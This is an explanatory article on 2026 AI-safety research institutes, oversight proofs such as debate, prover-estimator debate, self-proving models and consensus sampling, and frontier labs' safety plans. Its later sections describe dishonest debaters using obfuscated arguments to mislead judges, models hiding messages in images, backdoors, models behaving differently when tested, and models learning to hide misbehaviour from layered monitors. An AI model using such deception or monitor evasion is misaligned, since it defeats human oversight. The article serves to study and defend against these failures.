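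Learning theory in turn depends on other research, because it cannot determine what behaviour developers should aim for. If researchers found that a model's willingness to admit ignorance forms during one short period of training, developers could concentrate their most carefully checked examples in that period. Scalable oversight would help them decide which answers to reward.

Ideas can also move between areas as unsolved problems. For example, work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory that a specialist in another branch of complexity theory may already have the tools to settle. The founders also expect some ideas from long-term programmes such as agent foundations to be useful for today's language models well before those programmes are complete.

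All of this could happen between separate organisations, but the founders think it would take too long. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six chances to redirect each other's work. Colleagues who talk every week would have more than 150. The founders also want people working on different approaches to warn each other about the limits of automated research, since one team may notice a problem that the others have missed.

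A large organisation can also spread its fixed costs across more staff. Labs may withhold their most advanced models from outsiders with poor security, and good security requires specialists. Five security specialists would be a tenth of a staff of 50 but half of a staff of ten. The same applies to engineers who build tools for automated research.

The founders' main evidence that ideas will interact is their own collaboration between Timaeus and the alignment team at the AI Security Institute, which they found productive enough to join forces. However, it was between a nonprofit and part of the British government, so it also shows that useful exchange does not require a shared employer. The founders also stress the value of having talented people in the same building, but colleagues in London and Melbourne will not have that advantage.

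History gives some support to small groups. MIRI produced logical induction, ARC developed heuristic arguments and Timaeus applied singular learning theory to alignment, all without a large organisation. Separate groups are also less likely to share a mistake. Resolution's directors will have considerable freedom, but they will answer to the same person and depend at first on the same funder. In the example of the five approaches, if all five relied on the same doubtful assumption and so succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would drop from 41 per cent to 10 per cent.

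The founders stay outside the labs partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They admit that urgent work could narrow Resolution's research in the same way, and they hope to prevent this by making the portfolio part of the culture from the beginning and by supporting independent groups elsewhere.

They also concede that Resolution could weaken those groups by hiring people who might otherwise have led them. A shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly funders can spend money on new organisations, and Resolution does not plan to relieve it by training people who still need substantial mentoring. When it announced its grant, Resolution said it would pass a small part on to outside research to offset the harm. It has also promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. It would like to share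 its research tools too, but labs' security requirements may make that difficult.

On balance, the argument for a single organisation is stronger for combining and applying ideas than for finding new ones. Exchanging ideas quickly matters most once there are ideas to combine, and most of those have come from small teams with their own convictions. Resolution therefore has good reason to exist alongside such teams, but not to absorb them.

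Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. He said so in a debate with Irving at a conference in August 2026, and Irving indicated strong disagreement (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*, published on the forum LessWrong). If Yudkowsky is right, the choice between one large laboratory and several small ones makes little difference.

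### RESI

RESI will divide its research among working groups. Each group's leader or leaders will decide its structure, so one group might meet weekly for a year while another meets for one intensive month. As of September 2026, RESI had not yet chosen the topics or leaders, but it had listed some possible directions.

One research direction is verification and delegation, which concerns how to hand a task to a more powerful system and still check the result. For some tasks, checking is easy. Nobody knows how to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, but a laptop can multiply two proposed factors and confirm the answer almost instantly. A working group could ask which of the tasks that people want to give to AI have a similar check. Another direction is modular architectures, in which a system consists of separate parts.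 The remaining directions are cryptographic tools for AI safety, strategic behaviour and legal mechanisms.

This range explains why RESI wants economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. If a company uses an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers, a computer scientist can define which offers the agent may accept and try to prove that it will accept no others. An economist would ask whether a supplier could profit by giving the agent misleading information, and a lawyer would ask who pays if the agent agrees to something illegal. A proof that the agent will accept only permitted offers might not protect the company against these problems.

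RESI plans an active visitor programme, partly to stay in touch with frontier labs. A lab researcher who helps design a safety mechanism at RESI can take it back to their lab, and will know much more about how to adapt it than someone who has only read the paper. Resolution also hopes to work with labs, but its permanent staff will have to persuade people who did not take part in the research.

Visitors also leave, which will matter more for some of RESI's goals than for others. A theorist can find a good definition in a few weeks and keep refining it from home. But RESI also wants working demonstrations in real systems and intends to keep improving its AI research tools, and both need engineers who stay to fix problems. It will probably need a stable core of staff as well as visitors.

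The founders believe that a field can advance quickly once the right people converge on the right questions, as happened several times in cryptography. Their own history supports this to some extent, since Goldwasser and Micali were graduate students in the same department when they worked out their definition of secure encryption. They did so without an institute set up for the purpose, so although their success shows that the right pair of people can change a subject, it doesn't show whether an institute can bring such a pair together deliberately.

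RESI wants its researchers to share ideas early, make their work freely available and care less about publishing first. This is harder for junior researchers than for famous ones. If a young researcher describes half an idea in a seminar, an established colleague may finish it and receive most of the credit, and universities hire largely based on published work. RESI recognises the problem and promises to help junior researchers get credit and to support their careers.

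### MAISI

MAISI is modelled on a university mathematics department. Be Giant reports that it will hold learning and research seminars, set up working groups and invite guest lecturers. According to Hemmadi, it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members together for a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they will learn from and work with people who build the most advanced models. MAISI also plans to collaborate with the many AI safety organisations in the area.

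Most participants will be new to the subject, so MAISI has to teach them before it can expect results. Jacob Tsimerman wants to bring them up to date quickly on existing theories and make the most of work already done by others. If a semester lasts 15 weeks and the introduction takes four, 30 mathematicians will have 330 weeks of research time in total, or a little over six years of one person's work. A permanent staff of 40 would do that much in about two months.

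MAISI's larger effect may therefore come after the Bay Area semester ends. Participants who return to their universities can continue the research, teach it and give problems to their students. That would add to the supply of researchers, which Resolution finds so short. But some participants will go back to their old subjects, and nobody will know how many until after the first group leaves.

MAISI's plan allows participants to choose their own problems. Tsimerman, the scientific director, has made the inner workings of neural networks a central question, but a working group of established mathematicians is unlikely to take detailed instructions, because they are used to choosing what to work on and their jobs do not depend on MAISI.

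When speed requires it, MAISI will publish lecture notes, blog posts or work in other formats without waiting for peer review. Mathematicians already routinely post finished papers online before journals review them, since journals often take a year or more. The greater change from normal practice is publishing notes on unfinished work. This fits with Tsimerman's statement that MAISI is not interested in credit.

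Faster publication also means fewer checks. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, but not whether the definition at the start captures what people mean by safety. An experienced reviewer might notice that a theorem's assumptions exclude the hard part of the problem. At MAISI, the other participants and the readers of its notes will have to make these checks.

### A university centre and a state programme

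Theorists can also work on AI safety within an existing university, as they do at CoRe Safe AI (Conceptual Research on Safe AI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Early work on AI safety either dealt with the machines of its day, for example by trying to stop self-driving cars from crashing, or reasoned about future systems in terms of abstract agents. Once capable AI systems existed, researchers could run experiments on alignment. The centre welcomes these experiments, but it grew out of a concern that focusing only on current systems would distract people from problems that have not yet appeared. It wants theory about future AI that takes account of experimental results.

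At a university centre, professors usually choose their own questions within a common theme, and doctoral students do much of the research over several years. Researchers there have more time than a semester at MAISI provides and more freedom than most employers allow. But teaching and degree requirements take up some of that time, and the centre cannot easily move everyone to an urgent problem. Resolution made a similar point when it contrasted the frontier labs' tight feedback loops with research at "academic speed".

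The British funding agency ARIA uses outside teams for research instead of its own staff. Its programme directors define broad research areas, each containing programmes, and oversee the review, selection and funding of projects. The Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and belongs to the area Mathematics for Safe AI, which David Dalrymple set out in a document in November 2023.

Safeguarded AI aims to build what ARIA calls a gatekeeper, an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to reroute power through an electricity grid. A gatekeeper could use a mathematical model of the grid to check for a proof that no line would overload, and block the change if there was none. The proof would be only as reliable as the model. If the model left out the extra electricity people use in a heatwave, for instance, a change with a valid proof could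 still cause a blackout.

A single director can give many teams a common goal without requiring them to move. ARIA has also made 15 smaller grants outside the programme, each worth up to £500,000, for different mathematical approaches to verifying, understanding and controlling AI. The recipients include university researchers, the software company Galois and two small alignment groups: Timaeus, for Daniel Murfet's work on singular learning theory, and CORAL, for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents. This arrangement, in which one funder supports many independent groups, is close to the one Resolution's founders rejected for themselves. It allows more variety but gives the groups fewer chances to change each other's direction.

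In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research and moved Mathematics for Safe AI into another area, called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says the original remit continues in full, for both future programmes and small grants, and that the change did not affect any active funding.

| Organisation | Who sets the questions | Who does the work | How long people stay | How results come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
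| Resolution | Irving and the research directors | Salaried researchers and engineers, with AI agents | As permanent staff | Open publication after dual-use review |
| RESI | Leaders of working groups | Researchers from several disciplines, many of them visitors | For a visit or longer | Early and open sharing |
| MAISI | Tsimerman and the participants | Up to 30 mathematics faculty members | One semester | Lecture notes and blogs, without peer review when speed requires it |
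| CoRe Safe AI | Usually the professors | University researchers | For an academic post or a degree | Mainly academic papers |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Programme directors | Outside teams | For the length of a grant | Through the funded teams |

### Results so far

Of the three institutes founded in 2026, only Resolution has produced a research result. RESI and MAISI have only plans, and MAISI's first full semester begins in January 2027.

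Resolution translated the resolution of singularities into Lean. The researcher in charge first worked with AI agents on two plans, an outline that people could follow and a 112-page version divided into small steps. One agent then managed the project and assigned tasks to other agents, which worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the work was on track. The agents produced about 600,000 lines of code, according to Clark.

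Heisuke Hironaka had already proved this theorem in 1964, but the new work gave Resolution a library that researchers and AI agents can use to build further computer-checkable proofs. Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. The work has not yet made any AI system safer, and much more research is needed before the theorem could change how labs train their models.

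One researcher directed the project, so it did not need a large team. But the AI agents cost an estimated $135,000, about a fifth of even the largest of ARIA's small grants. A small group could do such a project once or twice, while Resolution can afford to do them routinely. The project also drew only on learning theory, which Timaeus brought to Resolution, so it does not yet test the founders' main claim that different areas will advance faster together.

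## What the institutes try to prove

Besides building tools such as Resolution's Lean library, the institutes hope to prove results about safety. These results are of several kinds, which rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

### Four kinds of assurance

The founders share the aim of a priori confidence, which means having good reason to believe a system is safe before training or releasing it. An engineer has this kind of confidence in a bridge after calculating how much weight it can carry, before the first lorry crosses. A proof could provide such confidence, but Resolution would also accept a better scientific understanding of deep learning. If researchers knew exactly how training data shape a model's behaviour, for instance, they could rule out some outcomes by examining the data. The confidence is justified only if this understanding also applies to the new system.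 If a theory holds for models with a billion parameters but fails for one a thousand times larger, the larger model's developers will be confident without good reason and may get no warning.

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training procedure makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low once quantities such as training time or data are large enough. The proof needs a definition of unsafe behaviour and assumptions about how the system learns, for example that it eventually finds the strategy with the highest reward. It may leave open how much training is enough. Suppose a theorem limits the chance of unsafe behaviour after n rounds of training to C/√n, where C is a constant. If C is 1, guaranteeing a chance of at most one in a million takes a trillion rounds. If C is 100, it takes ten thousand times as many, and if nobody knows C, developers cannot tell when to stop. Such guarantees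 exist for some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but Resolution's founders know of none for neural networks.

RESI calls a mechanism safe by design if its designers specify the safety property in advance and can analyse the guarantee before release. In railway signalling, for example, an interlocking system keeps a signal red unless the track ahead is clear, and engineers can check every combination of signals and points before the line opens. They assume that the sensors work, and their guarantee covers collisions between trains but not landslides. Combining safe mechanisms can also produce an unsafe system. Suppose one program can read private files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can do it together if the first can pass text to the second. RESI therefore plans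 to study which guarantees still hold when people combine mechanisms into larger systems.

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a certain kind can reach a certain goal under stated assumptions. Researchers can then stop looking for such a method, but they may still succeed by dropping an assumption or choosing a weaker goal. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. RESI's founders expect some impossibility results to show that they need to reformulate a problem.

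### Debate and the 2018 theorem

Debate is the best-developed attempt to prove something about alignment. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Suppose one system writes a large change to a computer program and the other looks for faults. The second system claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that relies on an outside library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

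Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to work out which questions a weak judge could answer in this way. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. It can take extremely long, because a computer can reuse memory. For example, a machine stepping through every value of a 100-digit binary counter, at a billion values per second, would need longer than the present age of the universe. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

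The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. A judge alone can settle only questions it can answer in polynomial time. If one AI system offers evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a second system replies, the judge can settle whether the first can make a statement that no reply can refute. More exchanges let it settle harder problems, and a polynomial number is enough for all of PSPACE.

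Adding up a long list shows why this works. Suppose a judge has to rule on the sum of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers. The first system states a total, and the second disputes it. The first must then state the sum of each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to its total. If the total is false, the sum of at least one half must be false, and the second system picks that half. The first then does the same for that half, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks it against the list. The judge has done 20 additions and one check instead of about a million additions. If the original total was true, the first system can give the correct sum every time, and the second will never find an error.

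The theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only". They thought debate would be useful if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can settle. In their own small experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This is weak evidence about human judges, whom a debater can also mislead with words.

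### Obfuscated arguments

In the dispute over the sum, the second system can be sure of picking a false half only if it can add up the numbers itself. Otherwise it has to guess. If just one number on the list is wrong, its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Beth Barnes ran into a problem of this kind at OpenAI, where Irving had hired her. She had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that she went through several rounds of finding a flaw in the rules and fixing it. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a remedy for AI debaters. A copy of the system is saved when it makes the statement, and the opponent can question that copy, which has no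 record of what was said later.

They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater defending a false answer looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, many times over. The result is a long argument with a few false steps, and even the debater does not know which steps are false. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. But a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the complaint does little to help the judge decide who is right.

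Prime numbers provide an example. A quick test can show that a 617-digit number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither contains one. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell which range held a factor could keep dividing that range until they found it, which is infeasible for numbers this large. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, since the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, but the arguments about physics had no comparable feature that would expose them.

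The discovery greatly weakens the 2018 result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. But experts are often right to be confident in conclusions they could not justify step by step to a layperson, for example when they draw on long experience, and the same may be true of AI systems. Irving thinks obfuscated arguments could affect any form of scalable oversight, which the frontier labs also rely on.

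*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offered one solution, a version of debate in which the honest side can win with a limited amount of computing. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. In the programming example, the first system would have to document how and why every part of its code works, although the judge would still examine only a little of it. This gives up the main advantage of the original scheme, in which the debaters only had to spell out the part in dispute.

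### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second system an easier task. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge. If the prover bet in the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses points.

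Suppose a prover defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 75 per cent, which is consistent with exactly one of the four being false. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that 75 per cent is too low, and a person then judges the subclaim. The prover gains 0.25 points if the subclaim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing from its obfuscated argument. An honest prover that knew all four subclaims were true would gain 0.25 points every time.

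The main theorem guarantees an honest prover with a suitable argument at least a certain average score against any estimator. It also shows that a dishonest prover earns less than that on average, apart from a small error term, against an estimator that uses only moderately more computing power than the prover. To be suitable, an argument must be stable, and the prover must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up.

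Stability means that small doubts about the parts of an argument add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Suppose a claim rests on four pieces of evidence, all of them sound, and holds as long as any three are sound. If an estimator assigns each piece a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that two or more are unsound is at most 2 per cent. If the claim needs all four pieces, the chance that it fails can be as high as 4 per cent. The stability parameter ρ is the ratio of the maximum doubt about the claim to the doubt about each piece, so it is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

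The difference becomes very large in a long argument. With four subclaims at each of ten levels, an argument has 4¹⁰ basic steps, or about a million. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ¹⁰, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4. In the second case, debate is no better than checking every step. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on several independent lines of evidence, as many do in science and law. It is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because a proof fails if any step fails. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

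An honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose even if its answer is correct, because the method cannot distinguish that argument from a dishonest one and rejects both. This is cautious, but Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell the two apart, and they believed that many important decisions depend on unstable arguments. Irving, a co-author of the new method, still told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

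The theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. Three other researchers found that the definition of stability did not support the proof, corrected it and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. A proof therefore justifies confidence only as far as people have checked it, at least until a computer has verified it.

### An impossibility result and a way around it

Debate also needs two equally able systems, one of which argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and use a single prover instead. The prover answers questions from a verifier, which can consult a person or a database only a few times.

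Earlier researchers had proved that no such method works for every computation that relies on outside judgements. If a result depends on a million human judgements and changing any one of them could reverse it, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements is wrong. A dishonest prover then has to falsify many judgements to change the result. If it has to falsify more than 1 per cent of them, the chance that a random check of 500 misses every false one is below 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. In the full method, the verifier must also check that the prover asked the person or database the right questions.

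Robustness closely resembles stability, and Barnes and Christiano had already written that people could trust a large argument if it would take many flaws together to make it wrong. All three groups arrived at nearly the same condition from different directions, which suggests that the condition reflects something about the problem itself and isn't just convenient for one proof. Developers could sometimes make the condition hold, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

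### Models that prove their answers

Two papers by RESI's founders, both older than the institute, show the cryptographic style of work it wants to encourage. A model that scores 90 per cent on an algebra test may still get a particular student's question wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) address this by training the model to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it works, so nobody has to trust the model.

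Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. To prove this, a model can show that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model can't prove that the answer is 12, because 12 does not divide 30, or that it is 3, because adding and subtracting multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. A short program can check all this, and no model, however capable or dishonest, can get it to accept a wrong answer.

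The definition combines a worst-case guarantee about the verifier with an average-case guarantee about the model. The verifier must be sound, which means that for every question and every possible prover, it accepts a wrong answer with a probability of at most s. The model is β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given source, the verifier accepts its answer with a probability of at least β. If β is 96 per cent and s is 0.1 per cent, the model is right at least 95.9 per cent of the time on those questions, and the user knows not to rely on an answer it cannot prove. If the questions become unusual, the model may fail much more often, but the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer stays at or below 0.1 per cent, a guarantee that ordinary testing cannot offer.

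Amit and colleagues also prove that one of their training methods converges, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks. Even if training goes badly, the verifier will be no easier to fool, though the model will often fail to convince it.

The larger limitation is that somebody has to define a correct answer precisely enough to write the verifier. This is possible for divisors and many other problems in mathematics and programming, but not yet for questions such as whether a contract is fair or whether a plan will harm people. Debate uses human judgement for such questions, so it lacks the certainty that a hand-written verifier provides.

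### Consensus sampling

Some dangers can't be detected by examining a model's output. For example, a model can hide a message in a picture so well that no feasible examination would reveal it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares several models to find answers that more than one of them could well have given. Adam Tauman Kalai worked on this while he was still at OpenAI.

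The method takes k models. The user assumes that at least s of them are safe but does not know which. The method makes up to R attempts. In each attempt, it picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates the probability of each of the k models giving that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer.

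The theorem covers any set of answers that someone might consider unsafe. The chance that the method gives an answer from this set is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In the proof, the chance that a single attempt produces a particular answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities for that answer. This is never more than the average probability of that answer across the s safest models. Adding these probabilities over all unsafe answers gives the limit for one attempt, and R attempts can multiply it by at most R.

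Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and three possible answers. The third model always gives the unsafe answer.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safe answer | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Second safe answer | 39.9% | 59.9% | 0% | 60% |
| Unsafe answer | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random would give the unsafe answer about a third of the time. With s = 2 and R = 10, the theorem limits the method's rate of unsafe answers to 10 × 0.1 per cent, or 1 per cent. The actual rate is about 0.25 per cent, and the method gives no answer about 0.6 per cent of the time.

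The method does so well here because the two safe models have 80 per cent of their probability in common. If they shared only 20 per cent, the method might give no answer up to 0.9^R of the time, where R is the number of attempts. That is about 35 per cent for ten attempts and 0.5 per cent for fifty, but the limit on unsafe answers would be five times as high with fifty attempts as with ten.

The main practical obstacle is getting enough overlap between models. Safe models may well agree on yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. But a long reply can be worded in so many ways that the overlap between two language models may shrink exponentially with the reply's length, in which case the method would rarely produce an answer.

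The other main assumption is that enough of the models are safe. If the second model in the table also always gave the unsafe answer, the method would never accept anything else. Kalai and his co-authors expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. The theorem covers only one prompt at a time, so risks can add up over repeated use.

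In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used two ordinary sources of images and one that hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37 per cent of prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered every prompt when allowed four. The researchers had made the third source easy to detect by having it assign a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to every other, so the experiment shows only that the method works as the theory predicts.

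Consensus sampling needs no definition of "unsafe", because the theorem holds for every possible set of unsafe answers. It therefore avoids ARC's difficulty in defining "catastrophic". However, the theorem does not cover harms that do not depend on any single answer, such as those that build up over many conversations.

### From idealised players to neural networks

Training may not produce the players that these theorems describe. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good enough estimator exists for every prover. But the proof constructs this estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to train an estimator and hope that it turned out about as good. Irving illustrates how training can go wrong with a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent. It learns moves that beat that opponent and loses badly to a strong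 one. Similarly, debaters may learn what works on a particular human judge.

The judges in the theorems are idealised too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Its own analysis allows for a fallible checker. Random mistakes by a judge are fairly harmless if an argument is robust. Systematic errors are worse because training can teach a debater to exploit them. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list these errors among the problems their method does not solve.

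Assumptions that are nearly true may not be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that once training reaches an equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that suitable arguments exist for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels. For 95 per cent accuracy, ε must be 0.01, so with ρ = 2 and ten levels, the assumptions can fail on only about five questions in a million. The requirement is so strict because an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/2,048 of a point on a typical question, but may lose a whole point where the assumptions fail. If they fail on 1 per cent of questions, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, although the method might still work.

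This objection is weaker against self-proving models and consensus sampling, whose safety guarantees do not depend on how neural networks learn. A badly trained model still cannot get a wrong answer past a sound verifier, and one unsafe model cannot make a consensus unsafe if the others are safe. But both methods have demanding requirements, and neither helps anyone train a safe model.

Resolution accepts much of the objection, since its planned guarantees rest on simplifying assumptions about training. It wants to bring real training as close as possible to those assumptions, so that the theorems give some confidence even where they do not strictly apply. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they also call their own theories toys and expect that a further experiment could strengthen any proof.

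Prover-estimator debate shows what this could involve. The theorem describes an equilibrium in which the estimator always responds almost as well as it can to the prover's current strategy. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. They also recommend giving the two systems different roles and asking for explicit probabilities, which many earlier experiments did not do. Developers could in theory tell from the prover's average score whether training had succeeded, but they would need separate evidence that the estimator was close to its best, because a high score might only mean that the estimator was weak.

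Irving also defends idealised models as a way to study systems that do not exist yet. Labs experiment on their most advanced models, but these are not superintelligent. A theorist can write down a simple model of a superintelligent debater and ask whether an oversight method would work on it. Irving says no current method provably does, even in such simple settings. If a method fails with ideal players, developers have good reason to doubt it before they try it at scale.

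The history of debate supports combining theory with experiment more than theory alone. Irving and others noticed early on that perfect play might take too much computing power, but Barnes's experiments showed how easily people could exploit this. Theoretical work then explained the failure and identified the kind of argument that avoids it. The new method will be hard to test properly with current models. Irving reports that their accuracy falls after only a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, whereas people can debate for hours.

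## What safety teams inside AI companies work on

Safety teams at the frontier labs start from the models their companies are already training, and often have to decide within weeks whether a model is fit to use. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he led Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that the leading labs all have roughly the same plan, which combines character training (trying to give a model good dispositions) with some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

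### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and sorts severe harms by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example to attack a water system. In misalignment, the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by confidently giving answers that it knows are false. In a mistake, the model does not know that its action will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed repair. Structural harms come from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

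The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most of the severe mistakes, and they think addressing structural harms often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

The lab's safety team plans for a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. It does so because it assumes what it calls approximate continuity. If computing power and research effort grow gradually, the team expects AI's general abilities to grow without large jumps. The lab can then test its methods on each new model and fix them before the next one. Progress could still be fast. If AI automates research, ten steps in ability might happen within a year, and the lab would still meet them in order but have little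 time to react to each.

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees, but wrote that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time".

The plan has two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also restrict and monitor the model as they would an employee who might be a spy. For example, a coding agent might get access to the project it is working on but not to the payroll, and the company would record what it does.

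### Character training and scalable oversight

*Alignment*, the page of Anthropic's alignment team, lists the design of an "ideal persona" for the company's Claude models among the team's tasks. According to Irving, Anthropic mostly explains to the model what good behaviour is and why, and adds a handful of hard rules, while OpenAI writes many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. Rules are easier to check, but a model may meet a situation that no rule covers. Irving knew less about DeepMind's approach.

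A model's character matters more once it helps to supervise other models. Irving suggests that today's algorithms might be good enough if developers could send a perfectly aligned superintelligence back in time to supervise its own training. In reality, the supervisor is always an earlier or weaker model, and nobody knows whether its good traits will carry over to its successors.

Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". The goal is to judge a model's answer as well as a person would if they understood all the model's reasons for it and could reflect on them for as long as they liked. One method is debate between two copies of a model, with a person as judge. People may be biased even about simple questions, so Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could model these biases and correct for them.

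Even a good supervisor can't correct a model's behaviour in situations that never come up in training, so developers look for inputs on which the model behaves badly and train it on those. Shah and colleagues call this robust training.

### Monitoring and evaluations

Labs also monitor their models in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal agents, in which automated checks run first, more capable AI reviewers investigate further, and people respond. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar hierarchy, because only monitors that use little compute can check everything.

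Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A first check catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so it flags about 10,000 actions in total. If a second reviewer checks these with the same accuracy, about 100 false alarms and eight harmful actions remain, which a small team can read in a day. But if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first, or is itself misaligned, the checks will work less well than these figures suggest. Shah and colleagues also warn against training a model to avoid setting off the monitor, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

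OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed sets of tests and with adversarial audits, which are designed to make a well-behaved model misbehave. Fixed tests let developers compare one model with the next. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

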